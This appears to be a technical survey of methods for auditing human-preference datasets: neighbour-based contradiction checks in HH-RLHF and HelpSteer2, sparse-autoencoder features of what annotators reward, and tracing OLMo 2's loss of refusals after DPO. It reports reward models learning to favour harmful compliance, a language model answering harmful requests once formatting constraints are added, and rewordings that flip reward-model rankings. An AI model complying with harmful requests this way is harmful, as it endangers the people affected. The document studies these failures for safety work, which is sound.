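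Adv_e(i) = (1/k) Σ ΔLL(j→i), for j in N(i)

Here is an invented pair with three neighbors:

| Example shown first | Probability of the recorded label | Likelihood shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | |
| Neighbor A | 0.30 | −0.69 |
| Neighbor B | 0.48 | −0.22 |
| Neighbor C | 0.66 | +0.10 |

The average shift is −0.27. If the median for the dataset were 0.05, this pair would be 0.32 below it. Song and colleagues rank pairs by their distance from the median and flag about the furthest 5%. They then show Gemini 3.1 Pro each flagged pair and the neighbor that contradicts it most (A in this example), and ask whether either label is plainly wrong.

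The ranking includes pairs far above the median as well as far below it, because a large rise can also be a bad sign. A label's probability has plenty of room to rise when it starts very low. If an example raises a label's probability from 0.05 to 0.20, the shift is +1.39, but the label is still probably wrong according to the model.

### Why closeness alone is not enough

The "Shapley" in the paper's title is a way of dividing credit among the members of a team. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, apply it to training data. An example's Shapley value is the average improvement from adding it to a training set, taken over every possible set of the other examples:

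φ_i = (1/N) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(N−1, |S|)

N is the number of examples, S is a set of examples that leaves out example i, v(S) is the performance of a model trained on S, and C(N−1, |S|) is the number of such sets with |S| examples. An exact calculation would normally require training a model on each of the 2^N possible sets.

Song and colleagues keep only the case where S is empty, and they put the example in the prompt instead of training on it. They report that this estimate uses about a nineteenth of the compute of a fuller estimate based on several examples at a time, and that the two correlate positively for every target they tested. A positive correlation can be weak, so this only modestly supports the shortcut.

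There is better evidence for restricting the method to near neighbors. In *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution*, Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2024) ranked examples by the effect of showing them in the prompt and by a gradient-based estimate of the effect of training on them. When the examples and test questions came from the same instruction dataset, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73 in one model and 0.54 in another. With examples from other kinds of tasks, the correlation was between 0.07 and 0.21. The correlation also fell as the content of the examples and test questions became less similar. So for a prompt with no close neighbors, the likelihood shift is weak evidence of how the examples would affect training.

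KNN-Shapley takes a different shortcut. It keeps the full Shapley formula but replaces the language model with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which predicts a label from the K closest examples. Jia and colleagues showed that the exact values can then be worked out by sorting the examples by distance. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, restate the rule, which is especially simple for K = 1. The farthest example gets 1/N if its label matches the test label and 0 if it doesn't. Every other example gets

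φ_i = φ_(i+1) + (m_i − m_(i+1))/i

where i = 1 is the closest example and m is 1 for a matching label and 0 otherwise. Suppose that there are three examples and only the middle one has the wrong label. From nearest to farthest, their values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. They add up to 1, the classifier's score on this test case, and most of the credit goes to the close example with the matching label.

KNN-Shapley values depend only on the order of the distances and on whether labels match. In Song and colleagues' test, they had a correlation of 0.0003 with the examples' usefulness to a language model. Two prompts can be close because they share a topic while their labels follow different rules, and a classifier that uses only distances and labels can't detect this. However, the test measured agreement with the language model, not success at finding bad labels. Wang and Jia used KNN-Shapley values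 to detect mislabeled examples in ordinary classification datasets, where close examples usually share a label.

### Contradictions in HH-RLHF

Song and colleagues flagged 8,500 of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF and obtained verdicts from Gemini on 8,485 comparisons. Gemini confirmed a contradiction in 3,516 (41%) of them. It found one label wrong in 3,016 of these and faulted both labels in the other 500.

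In one confirmed contradiction from the test set, a user who has been drinking asks whether it is safe to drive. The annotator chose a response that suggests trying to drive as a test over one that advises against driving drunk and offers to call a car. In the neighboring pair, a user wants help cheating their way out of a drunk-driving charge, and the annotator correctly chose a refusal. The two prompts share a subject but ask for different things. A reader could see that the first label is wrong without the second pair, so the comparison was mainly useful for drawing attention to the error.

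That fits Gemini's instructions, which let it confirm a contradiction only if at least one label is objectively wrong. The audit therefore uses inconsistency to search for mislabeled pairs and leaves out conflicts where both choices are defensible. The confirmed errors in the training set include dangerous advice, invented facts, needless refusals, text that breaks off mid-sentence and preachy answers.

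Since the error may be in the neighbor's label, the 41% figure overstates how often the flagged pair is wrong. Gemini found fault with the flagged pair itself in 32.4% of comparisons, against 14.9% for pairs chosen at random. That is an improvement by a factor of 2.2, but the factor depends on the control group. In a separate test, Song and colleagues drew 350 pairs from each of several groups and always compared them with the neighbor that contradicted them most:

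| Group | Share of pairs at fault |
|---|---|
| Never flagged | 12.0% |
| Random | 19.7% |
| Lowest exemplified advantage | 32.1% |
| Highest exemplified advantage | 36.6% |

Here the flagged groups had 1.6 and 1.9 times the error rate of random pairs. Song and colleagues also reversed the measure, scoring each pair by how much it helped or hurt the predictions for its neighbors. Pairs with extreme scores were mislabeled about as often as random pairs.

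The audit misses most of the labels that Gemini would reject. If the 14.9% rate from the random sample holds for the whole training set, Gemini would reject the labels of about 24,000 pairs, but the audit confirmed only 3,873. A careful second annotator might reverse even more than 24,000, a quarter of all labels.

Song and colleagues tested two simpler filters that score each pair without using its neighbors. One uses the likelihood of the recorded label, and the other uses the gap between the two responses. Each missed over 99% of the 968 records in the tail where the conflict can be detected only from the neighbors. But this test favors their method, because it includes only records that are hard to spot without neighbors. A more demanding comparison uses each pair's DPO loss after 600 training steps. Given one confirmed contradiction and one other pair, that loss ranks the contradiction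 as more suspicious 70.6% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the exemplified advantage. Both methods take about 10 hours on a single A100 processor. But the loss is available only after training has begun, which is too late for cleaning the data before training.

The choice of embedding model made little difference. On the test set, the audit confirmed 191 faulty records with the original embedding model and 178 with an unrelated one, BGE-M3. With five nearest neighbors instead of 15, it confirmed 177. Replacing Qwen3.5-9B, which computes the likelihoods, with Gemma3-12B reduced the number to 152.

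### Top ratings in HelpSteer2

HelpSteer2 should be harder to fault because its makers checked the ratings much more carefully. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three annotators rate each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. They dropped about half of all annotations and removed responses whose ratings differed by more than two points. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect.

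Song and colleagues took the 8,433 training responses with the top rating of 4 and looked for similar ones rated 0 or 1. Their filters left 70 comparisons. Gemini judged the top rating to be wrong in 18 of these, but in only 4 of 70 random comparisons. The first rate is 4.5 times the second, although with so few cases a 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 1.6 to 13.

In one of the 18, a student asked for studies on systems for reporting road conditions. The response listed five citations that Song and colleagues couldn't verify, and it received a 4. A response in a similar conversation cited equally doubtful statistics and received a 1. Having several annotators rate the same response doesn't catch this kind of error, because the annotators of one response can agree with each other and still apply a different standard from the annotators of the other.

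Judging responses one at a time can also be unreliable. In the first version of the study, Song and colleagues had a language model check every top-rated response without comparing it to a neighbor. The model judged 38% of the ratings wrong, which they considered implausible.

### How far to trust the arbitrators

All of these error counts depend on a language model's judgment. Song and colleagues acknowledge that human verification on this scale would be too expensive and that LLM judges have biases. They tested how much the choice of judge matters by giving three models the same 448 comparisons from the HH-RLHF test set. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged a contradiction in 38.4%, Llama 4 Maverick in 35.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 25.2%. All three agreed on only 48% of the comparisons.

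Three judges answering independently at those rates would all agree about 33% of the time, so the actual agreement is not far above chance. Song and colleagues attribute the differences to how strict each model is about calling a label objectively wrong, but strictness explains only a small part of the disagreement. If the models had ranked the cases in the same order and differed only in their threshold for calling a label wrong, all three would have agreed on 87% of the cases.

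The verdicts aren't arbitrary, though. Gemini repeated its verdict in 90 of the 99 training comparisons it judged twice, and it showed no clear tendency to fault the record that came first. Song and colleagues also asked three other models to choose between the responses in the 191 records that Gemini had faulted. These models disagreed with the human label 73% to 83% of the time, compared with 35% to 39% on the full test set. For the 38 records that all three arbitrators faulted, the range was 87% to 95%.

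These models could share the arbitrators' biases, so their votes are not independent confirmation. The unanimous cases are probably real errors. The rest of the 191 are better treated as possible errors for a person to check, as are the 3,873 training records, which only Gemini judged.

### What happens to flagged pairs in training

Song and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on all of HH-RLHF and tracked how well it learned different groups of labels. They measured reward accuracy, the share of pairs on which the trained model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. Early in training, they also checked for gradient conflict, which occurs when the model's overall parameter change over the next 500 steps points in a direction that would increase a pair's loss.

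| Group | Reward accuracy after 1,200 steps | Gradient conflict after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Never flagged | 71.3% | 37.0% |
| Flagged but cleared by Gemini | 64.5% | 44.9% |
| Confirmed contradictions | 41.2% | 56.7% |

The model eventually preferred the rejected response in most of the confirmed contradictions, despite being trained on the opposite label. The conflict appeared before the losses had separated. After 100 steps, the average loss was 0.704 for confirmed contradictions and 0.700 for cleared pairs.

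These results show that the confirmed labels go against what the model learns from the rest of HH-RLHF, but not that the majority is right. They also reflect Gemini's verdicts more than the neighbor scores. Reward accuracy was 44.9% among randomly chosen pairs that Gemini judged faulty, almost as low as among those the audit found. It was 55.5% among all the flagged pairs, before Gemini's review.

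Cleaning the data helped a little. Song and colleagues trained new models on several versions of the dataset and tested them on 8,486 held-out pairs, including 142 whose labels they had flipped on Gemini's advice:

| Training data | Reward accuracy, all test pairs | Reward accuracy, 142 corrected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2% | 69.0% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 69.6% | 71.8% |
| All flagged pairs deleted, without Gemini's review | 69.7% | 72.5% |
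| Wrong labels flipped, first run | 69.5% | 72.5% |
| Wrong labels flipped, second run | 69.8% | 70.4% |

The largest accuracy gains are about 0.6 points overall and 3.5 points on the corrected pairs. On 142 pairs, 3.5 points is only five more correct answers, and two runs with the same flipped labels differ by three answers. A replication gives firmer evidence. Five runs on the original data and five on the repaired data each continued for 254 steps from a shared checkpoint at step 1,000. Accuracy on the corrected pairs was 71.9% with the repaired data and 68.3% with the original, and every run on the repaired data beat every run on the original. The overall gain was just 0.15 points, but these runs used the repaired data only for the last fifth of training, which may be too short for the full effect to appear.

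Deleting every flagged pair worked about as well as deleting or flipping only the ones Gemini faulted, even though Gemini cleared most of the flagged pairs. A developer who just wants a slightly better model may not need the expensive review. The review matters more for correcting a benchmark or finding out what annotators got wrong. The gains on the corrected test pairs depend on Gemini's judgment, since Gemini supplied both those labels and the corrections to the training data.

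### Protecting rare prompts

A pair with no close neighbors can look inconsistent because the examples shown with it are irrelevant. To avoid deleting such pairs, Song and colleagues score how rare each prompt is, based on its position in the network of neighbors. The audit never deletes a pair whose score is above 0.9. It can still flip the pair's label, because that doesn't remove the prompt from the dataset.

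A related and widely used measure of isolation is the k-occurrence, the number of other records that count a given record among their k nearest neighbors:

O_k(i) = number of records j with i in N(j)

With k = 15, each record appears in an average of 15 neighbor lists, but the counts are often very uneven in high-dimensional spaces. *scikit-hubness* (2019), which presents software for this problem, describes "hubs" that appear in very many neighbor lists and "antihubs" that appear in none. A hub's label can influence too many other records, so in an audit like this one, a single mislabeled hub could make many correctly labeled pairs look suspect.

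An antihub is not necessarily an unusual prompt. *GICDM* (2026) shows that the share of antihubs rises with the number of dimensions even when the points come from a standard bell-shaped distribution with no special outliers. Any rarity score based on neighbor lists may therefore protect some ordinary prompts along with the rare ones.

In HH-RLHF, the rule protected 2,409 prompts, but only 39 of them were among the confirmed errors, so the rule changed the cleaned datasets very little. The retraining results therefore can't show whether it preserved anything useful. It is still a sensible precaution because the neighbor evidence is weakest for these prompts.

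### Whether activations carry the label

Song and colleagues use latent space only to find similar prompts and leave the labels to language models. In August 2026, Galatolo and Beloucif tested whether the activations themselves contain the label. The activations of chosen and rejected responses mostly overlap but have different centers. They compared the two groups in nine settings, pairing three model families with three datasets, and found a statistically significant difference in eight. In one of their tests, which compares the groups across all dimensions at once, the exception was Llama 3.2 on UltraFeedback.

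Galatolo and Beloucif also report very large effect sizes, with Cohen's d ranging from 2.63 to 3.75. Cohen's d is the distance between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. If d were 2.63 along a single direction and both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a simple cutoff would sort over 90% of responses correctly. Yet their linear probes were right only about 60% of the time on HH-RLHF and no more than about 80% on Nectar, the easiest dataset.

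High dimensionality could explain much of this mismatch. Suppose d is the square root of the summed squares of the standardized differences in all coordinates. With 1,000 coordinates, a difference of just 0.1 in each would give a d of √(1,000 × 0.01), or about 3.2. Chance alone could produce a similar d. For two independent samples of 250 responses each with no true difference, the expected squared difference is 2/250, or 0.008, per coordinate. Over 1,000 coordinates these sum to 8, which gives a d of about 2.8.

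The significance tests are more reliable on this point. The test across all dimensions compares the real gap with gaps computed from shuffled labels in the same number of dimensions. The centers therefore very likely differ, but the d values don't show that chosen and rejected responses are easy to tell apart. The test's own measure of the gap was tiny on HH-RLHF (0.004 to 0.009) and about six to nine times as large on Nectar.

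Even a weak signal can be useful for labeling new data. Galatolo and Beloucif trained probes on 500 labeled pairs and used them to label up to 50,000 others, a method called label propagation. On HH-RLHF, four of the five language models they trained with DPO on these labels beat models trained on the original 500 pairs alone. But the propagated labels were only about as useful as 1,000 to 2,500 original ones, and models trained with DPO on all 50,000 original labels did better still.

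The same probes would be poor tools for auditing individual pairs, because their predictions contradict far too many HH-RLHF labels to treat every mismatch as a labeling error. Keeping only the confident predictions hardly improved accuracy, and the researchers found no consistent pattern when they read the most confident mistakes. The probes were also 5 to 15 points less accurate when given a response without its alternative, which left their accuracy on HH-RLHF close to chance.

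## What seven human-feedback datasets reward

Audits that compare similar pairs, like Song and colleagues', miss any unwanted rule that annotators followed consistently. To find such a rule, an auditor needs a summary of what the labels reward across the whole dataset.

Movva and colleagues developed a method that produces this summary without a list of traits to look for. They applied it to seven datasets. HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and LMArena (the newer name for Chatbot Arena) appeared earlier in this report. In Community Alignment and PRISM, annotators discuss values and contentious topics with chatbots. The last two are a collection of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes and the preference data for Tulu 3, a family of open models. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems.

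### From difference vectors to features

Movva and colleagues use text embeddings, not the trained model's activations. They embed the two responses without the prompt, put them in random order as A and B, and subtract B's vector from A's. The result is a list of 1,536 numbers that mean little individually. A sparse autoencoder then converts this list into a few features that people can often interpret.

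An autoencoder is a neural network that converts its input into another form and reconstructs the input from it. In a sparse autoencoder, most of the numbers in the intermediate form must be zero. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain the reasoning: a dataset may contain many concepts, but a single text usually contains only a few. In outline, the network computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

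x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the input vector, z is the list of features and x̂ is the reconstruction. TopK sets all but the largest entries to zero, and training adjusts the W and b terms to make the squared error ‖x̂ − x‖² small. Each feature has a direction in the input space, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of a few of these directions plus a constant.

Movva and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder with 32 features and limit it to about four active features per pair on average. The limit applies to batches of pairs, so two very different responses can activate more than four features and two similar ones fewer. Unlike many sparse autoencoders, this one keeps negative values. A positive value means response A has more of the feature, and a negative value means B does.

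K-means also approximates each vector, but with a single cluster center, so every pair belongs to exactly one group. Suppose response A refuses in a formal paragraph, while B complies with a bulleted list and a joke. K-means must assign this pair to a cluster for refusals, formatting or humor, or to one for that particular mixture. A sparse autoencoder can record all three differences. K-means with 32 clusters can describe only 32 kinds of pair, while a sparse autoencoder with 32 features, four of them active and each pointing in either direction, has 575,360 possible combinations, even before counting how strong each feature is.

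Features also let an auditor choose what to group by. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, clustered 1,000 solutions to school math problems. With ordinary text embeddings, the clusters followed the subject of the problem, such as money or travel times. The researchers then clustered the solutions using only the 500 features most related to step-by-step reasoning, taken from a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. These clusters followed the style of the solution, such as whether it used "first" and "then" or "so" and "since", but they were harder to tell apart. A language model that saw only the cluster descriptions put 55% to 75% of solutions in the right style cluster, compared with 42% to 98% for the subject clusters.

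### Naming the features and estimating their effects

The autoencoder doesn't label its features. To describe one, Movva and colleagues show GPT-5 five pairs in which the feature is especially strong and ask what distinguishes the responses. They collect five candidate descriptions this way. For each candidate, a smaller model reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits the description better, if either does. They keep the description whose marks correlate best with the feature's values, and drop the feature if that correlation isn't statistically significant.

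On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed. Only 4.9 passed when the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions of variation, and 12.7 passed when they used the individual embedding coordinates that varied most. The autoencoder's features are therefore much easier to describe, but the descriptions are still loose, with an average correlation of only 0.33. The correlation is low partly because the marks don't record how strongly a feature is present.

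The last step brings in the annotators' choices. For each feature j, a logistic regression estimates

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β_j z_j + γℓ)

where z_j is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count and α is a constant. A positive β_j means that annotators tended to choose the response with more of the feature, after allowing for length. Without the length term, many features would partly reflect a general preference for longer answers.

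Movva and colleagues report each effect as a change in win rate, which is a response's predicted chance of winning when it has more of the feature than the other response, minus its chance when it has less. If a feature's effect is −31 points and everything else is balanced, the response with more of the feature wins about 34% of the time and the other wins about 66%.

### What a dataset can measure

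The first two steps don't use the labels. They show how the paired responses differ, and so which preferences a dataset can measure. The regression then shows which preferences the annotators expressed.

PRISM and Community Alignment both asked annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mostly in tone and in whether they engage with the question at all. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with diverse values. Those answers are similar in style but differ in content, such as whether they mention the environment or social justice. A developer who wanted to know how people weigh such values would learn little from PRISM's pairs, however careful the annotators were. Running the first two steps before hiring annotators would reveal this problem while it was still cheap to fix.

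### How much of the labels the features explain

To test the features, Movva and colleagues used them to predict the labels in five datasets. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair that A won than to one that B won. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For comparison, they trained one predictor on the full text embeddings and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B as a reward model:

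| Dataset | Features | Full embeddings | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 |

On LMArena, the features achieve 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, so their descriptions cover most of what a model of this size can learn from the votes. On HH-RLHF, they achieve only 30%, so the features found there may be real, but their descriptions leave out most of what determines the labels.

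A second test used explanations that some Community Alignment annotators wrote for their choices. A language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the four active features of each pair. At least one feature matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The high rate for random features shows that many matches are loose. The language model was also told to ignore direction, so a feature about avoiding a topic counted as a match even if the annotator had praised the response for raising it. The test is therefore stronger evidence for the topics identified than for the signs of their effects.

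The method also found more features that predicted the labels than Inverse Constitutional AI did, which prompts a language model to propose the principles behind annotators' choices.

### Datasets that reward opposite behavior

In most of the datasets, annotators generally preferred direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. On LMArena, headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate by 19 points after controlling for length.

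On refusals, the datasets differ:

| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual roleplay or descriptions | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 points |
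| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfills a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 points |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |

LMArena's voters penalized refusals, while HH-RLHF's annotators favored refusing violent or illegal requests by 14 points. The LMArena feature is broader, since it includes refusals of every kind. But when Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs where that feature was strongest, they found that the refusals were usually appropriate and that voters had chosen the response that supplied the toxic or sexual content. HH-RLHF's annotators marked down responses that deflected, so they didn't favor evasion in general.

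To compare the datasets more directly, the researchers had a language model judge the same 12 features in 10,000 random pairs from each of the five datasets. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it on HH-RLHF. An informal tone was a clear advantage on LMArena and the biggest disadvantage on PRISM. Reddit users liked responses that took a critical stance and stressed harms, but Community Alignment's annotators didn't.

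These conflicts matter because developers often train on several datasets at once. Suppose refusals are preferred in 34% of comparisons in one dataset and 57% in another, roughly what the LMArena and HH-RLHF effects imply. If a reward model is trained on equal numbers of both and can't distinguish them, its best prediction is about 46%, which is slightly unfavorable to refusals and matches neither dataset. A real reward model also receives the prompt and may learn to separate the cases, so the result of mixing is hard to predict. Because the inconsistent pairs are split between datasets, an audit of either one alone would not reveal the conflict.

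A strong effect can also be misleading. On Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as center or left-leaning. The annotators probably disliked irrelevant advice. For example, when one user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the losing response recommended renting or buying secondhand to protect the environment. But a reward model could learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, including in answers to questions about it. Adding pairs in which the topic is relevant would be a better remedy than flipping these labels, which would reward irrelevant answers.

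### Flipping a thousand LMArena votes

Movva and colleagues ranked the LMArena pairs by the strength of the refusal feature, flipped the labels on up to 1,000 of the top pairs, and trained a Llama 3.2 3B reward model on the result. The votes came from two releases of about 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons before filtering, so the flips affected a small part of the data.

They tested the reward model on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing reward models. In its safety section, each of the 450 prompts comes with one response that doesn't comply and three that do. The reward model is right if it gives the noncompliant response the highest score, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The model trained on the original votes was right on only 8.9% of the prompts because it had learned to prefer compliance. The model trained with 1,000 labels flipped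 was right on 46.2%. Accuracy on the other sections, which include math and instruction following, changed by no more than the margin of error.

This is strong evidence that the feature picked out influential pairs, since a few hundred to a thousand labels accounted for much of the model's bias against refusals. Flipping labels also suits this problem better than it suited the poor prompts in Yeh and Li's comparison, because here the rejected response was often the one a developer would want.

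The repaired model is still weak on safety, since leading reward models score above 90% on the same section. It may also have started to prefer needless refusals. The safety section can't detect this because the right answer to every item is the response that doesn't comply, so a reward model that always favored refusing would score 100%. The other sections compare responses on matters such as accuracy and relevance and don't specifically test for needless refusals.

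The experiment also didn't include training a chatbot with the repaired reward model and counting its refusals. According to Malik and colleagues, a good benchmark score is necessary for successful RLHF but not sufficient. They trained language models with 17 reward models and found that some of the highest-scoring reward models gave poor results, particularly when the reward model and the language model came from different model families. Benchmark scores did correlate strongly (0.87) with how well a reward model picked the best of 16 candidate answers, but those tests covered skills such as math, coding and factual recall, and none measured safety.

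It's also debatable whether the flipped votes were errors. LMArena's visitors apparently did prefer the unsafe answers. Their votes contradict the developer's standard, but they were never asked to apply it. Flipping the votes to match that standard is reasonable for training a safe model, but the corrected dataset no longer records what people chose.

LMArena also uses these votes to rank models on its leaderboard. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings with the 1,000 labels flipped, the ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. On this scale, a 112-point lead corresponds to winning about 66% of comparisons.

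### Preferences that differ between annotators

An average effect can hide disagreement. In Community Alignment, many annotators judged enough conversations for Movva and colleagues to estimate each person's preferences separately. They replaced the single coefficient β_j with one for each annotator a:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β_(j,a) z_j + γℓ), with β_(j,a) ~ N(β_j, τ_j²)

The second part assumes that annotators' coefficients for feature j follow a bell curve with mean β_j and standard deviation τ_j. A large τ_j means annotators disagree about the feature.

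Annotators disagreed most by far over paragraphs versus lists. The mean slope for paragraphs was −0.37, so most annotators preferred lists, but the standard deviation was 0.42. Movva and colleagues estimate that about 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. This follows almost directly from the bell curve, since zero is 0.88 standard deviations (0.37/0.42) above the mean and about 19% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. Because the figure comes from a model rather than a count of people, it would change if the true distribution had another shape. The ranking of features by disagreement is more reliable, since it was similar when the researchers split the annotators into two halves and analyzed each separately.

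An audit that treated the majority's taste as the standard would count this minority's consistent choices as errors. Flipping those labels would make the dataset more uniform but less accurate about what those people want. A model can instead adapt to each annotator. Movva and colleagues adjusted only the paragraph slope for each of the more active annotators, using up to 16 of that person's conversations. This improved the AUC on the person's other conversations by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but adjusting a single slope lets a developer adapt a model to someone's taste in formatting without also adapting it to their politics.

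### What the features miss

Text embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct, because two responses that give different dates for the same event can have nearly identical vectors. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objective answers partly for this reason, so their method would miss the invented facts that Song and colleagues found in their audit.

The embeddings also leave out the prompt, so a refusal to help with a burglary and a refusal to help with a recipe can activate the same feature, though only the first is appropriate. Adding the prompt made little difference on average, but on HH-RLHF, letting the prompt and response interact raised the embeddings' AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. An auditor should read the prompts before flipping pairs that a response-only feature has flagged.

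The number of features is another compromise. On Community Alignment, using 32 features produced 24 distinct ones with reliable descriptions, while using 128 produced 72. The extra features didn't improve the predictions, but some could describe a rare behavior that a developer would want to know about.

The effects are also correlations. Each regression controls for length but usually not for the other features. If refusals on LMArena also tend to lack headings and lists, part of the 31-point penalty could reflect plain formatting. The researchers checked one such overlap and found that responses without sexual content still did worse after they controlled for refusals, and after they removed every pair with an explicit refusal. As they point out, a model can learn from a correlation whether or not the feature caused the annotators' choices, so even a spurious feature is useful as a warning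 about training.

Peng and colleagues sensibly suggest using sparse autoencoders to find concepts that nobody thought to look for, rather than to detect known ones. Across 113 classification tasks, classifiers that used a sparse autoencoder's features detected known concepts no better than classifiers that used the original activations. This is unsurprising, because the reconstruction loses information. Once an auditor has a description such as "refuses the user's request", a language model can check every pair for it directly, without the feature's values. The LMArena experiment instead used those values to choose its 1,000 pairs, so a direct check might have picked better ones.

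### Features that change when the wording does

A description of the data doesn't show which features a trained reward model will rely on. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines this by applying sparse autoencoders to reward models' activations instead of text embeddings. The researchers took HH-RLHF test pairs that a reward model ranked correctly and searched for small rewordings that kept the meaning but reversed the ranking. They succeeded for 31% to 53% of the pairs across four reward models.

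The researchers kept rewording until the ranking changed or they ran out of attempts, so these rates don't measure everyday errors. In Revel and colleagues' test, which is closer to ordinary use, rewording lowered the reward model's agreement with human labels by only three percentage points. Still, a small rewording can be enough to change a ranking. If an audit flags a pair because a reward model prefers the rejected response, the cause may be a few words rather than a wrong label.

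The reversals were clearly detectable in the sparse features. A classifier that compared the features of the two responses could tell reworded pairs from originals with 92% to 95% accuracy. With the raw activations, its accuracy was only 51% to 56%, barely better than guessing. This may be because the autoencoder processes each token before the researchers average over the response, so a feature that is active on only a few words can survive the averaging. Averaging the raw activations may obscure the same signal.

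The conference abstract of *Preference Instability in Reward Models* offers the hypothesis that the instability occurs because the reward models rely on features that predict preferences in training but change easily with wording. The paper's attempts at a repair only partly support this. Suppressing the 200 features that rose most in the altered texts restored the correct ranking for 26% to 44% of the reworded pairs. It also reversed 8% to 23% of the rankings that had been correct before any rewording, so at least some of the suppressed features were helping the reward models judge ordinary responses.

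## Tracing a loss of refusals to OLMo 2's preference data

Movva and colleagues started with datasets and worked out what the labels reward. An auditor can also start with a trained model's behavior and look for the preference pairs that caused it, as Xiao and Aranguri did with OLMo 2 7B. They compared pairs using the model's own activations instead of a separate text-embedding model, then retrained the model on edited data to check whether the pairs they had found were responsible.

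### What changed during DPO

Before DPO, OLMo 2 7B refused many harmful requests with or without an added instruction about form, such as a word limit or a tone. After DPO, it still refused the plain requests but often complied when such an instruction followed. On one prompt with a word limit, the share of harmful answers rose from 0% before DPO to 95% after.

Xiao and Aranguri first noticed this in LMSYS-Chat-1M and drew their test prompts from it. They used a text search to find prompts with an added constraint, usually in parentheses, and GPT-5-mini to pick out those with a harmful request. They then sampled 100 answers to each of 120 prompts and had GPT-5-mini score them. The share of harmful answers rose sharply during DPO, and it rose even more in the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. It also jumped on a separate set of more natural prompts. A similar problem later appeared in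 OLMo 3. Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops the models, reports that Goodfire traced part of it to preference pairs in the newer Dolci dataset.

Standard tests barely showed the loss of refusals. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the models' technical report, gives the 7B model an average safety score of 94.6 before DPO and 93.7 after it. The model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 66.9 to 73.0. A developer looking only at these scores would conclude that the model had become better at following instructions and was almost as safe as before.

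### Ratings that left out harm

The labeling method is a possible cause. Each GPT-4o grade was the average of four ratings, for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, none of which measures harm.

OLMo 2 follows the recipe in *Tulu 3* (2024), where each rating runs from 1 to 5. Here are some invented ratings for two responses to a harmful request with a word limit:

| Response | Helpfulness | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Average |
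|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies within the limit | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Refuses politely | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.25 |

The compliant response would win easily, even if GPT-4o recognized that the request was harmful.

Precise constraints are also common in this data. About 98,000 of the 377,743 prompts (26%) come from sources built around them. *Tulu 3* created the largest such source by sampling ordinary instructions and attaching constraints to them. In another source, the rejected response answers a version of the prompt with one constraint relaxed, so training on the pair directly rewards meeting that constraint. The model may have learned to satisfy constraints regardless of the request. Retraining without these sources would test that explanation.

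### From changed answers to a probe

Xiao and Aranguri describe both the change in behavior and the training pairs with difference vectors. For a test prompt that the model answers differently after DPO, the behavior difference vector is

b = h(answer after DPO) − h(answer before DPO)

Here h is the mean-pooled activation vector for an answer. A preference pair's datapoint difference vector, d, is h for the chosen answer minus h for the rejected one. The pre-DPO model computes all of these activations, even for answers the model wrote after DPO, so b and d can be compared directly. If they point the same way, the pair rewards the kind of change that DPO produced.

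To build a probe for the lost refusals, the researchers had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests and added one to three formatting instructions to each, from a list of 12. They sampled 100 answers from the model before and after DPO, with and without the added instructions, and GPT-5-mini scored the answers for toxicity. They kept the 150 prompts for which the model gave harmful answers only after DPO with the instructions present. The probe p is the average of these prompts' behavior difference vectors, and each training pair's score is the cosine similarity between d and p.

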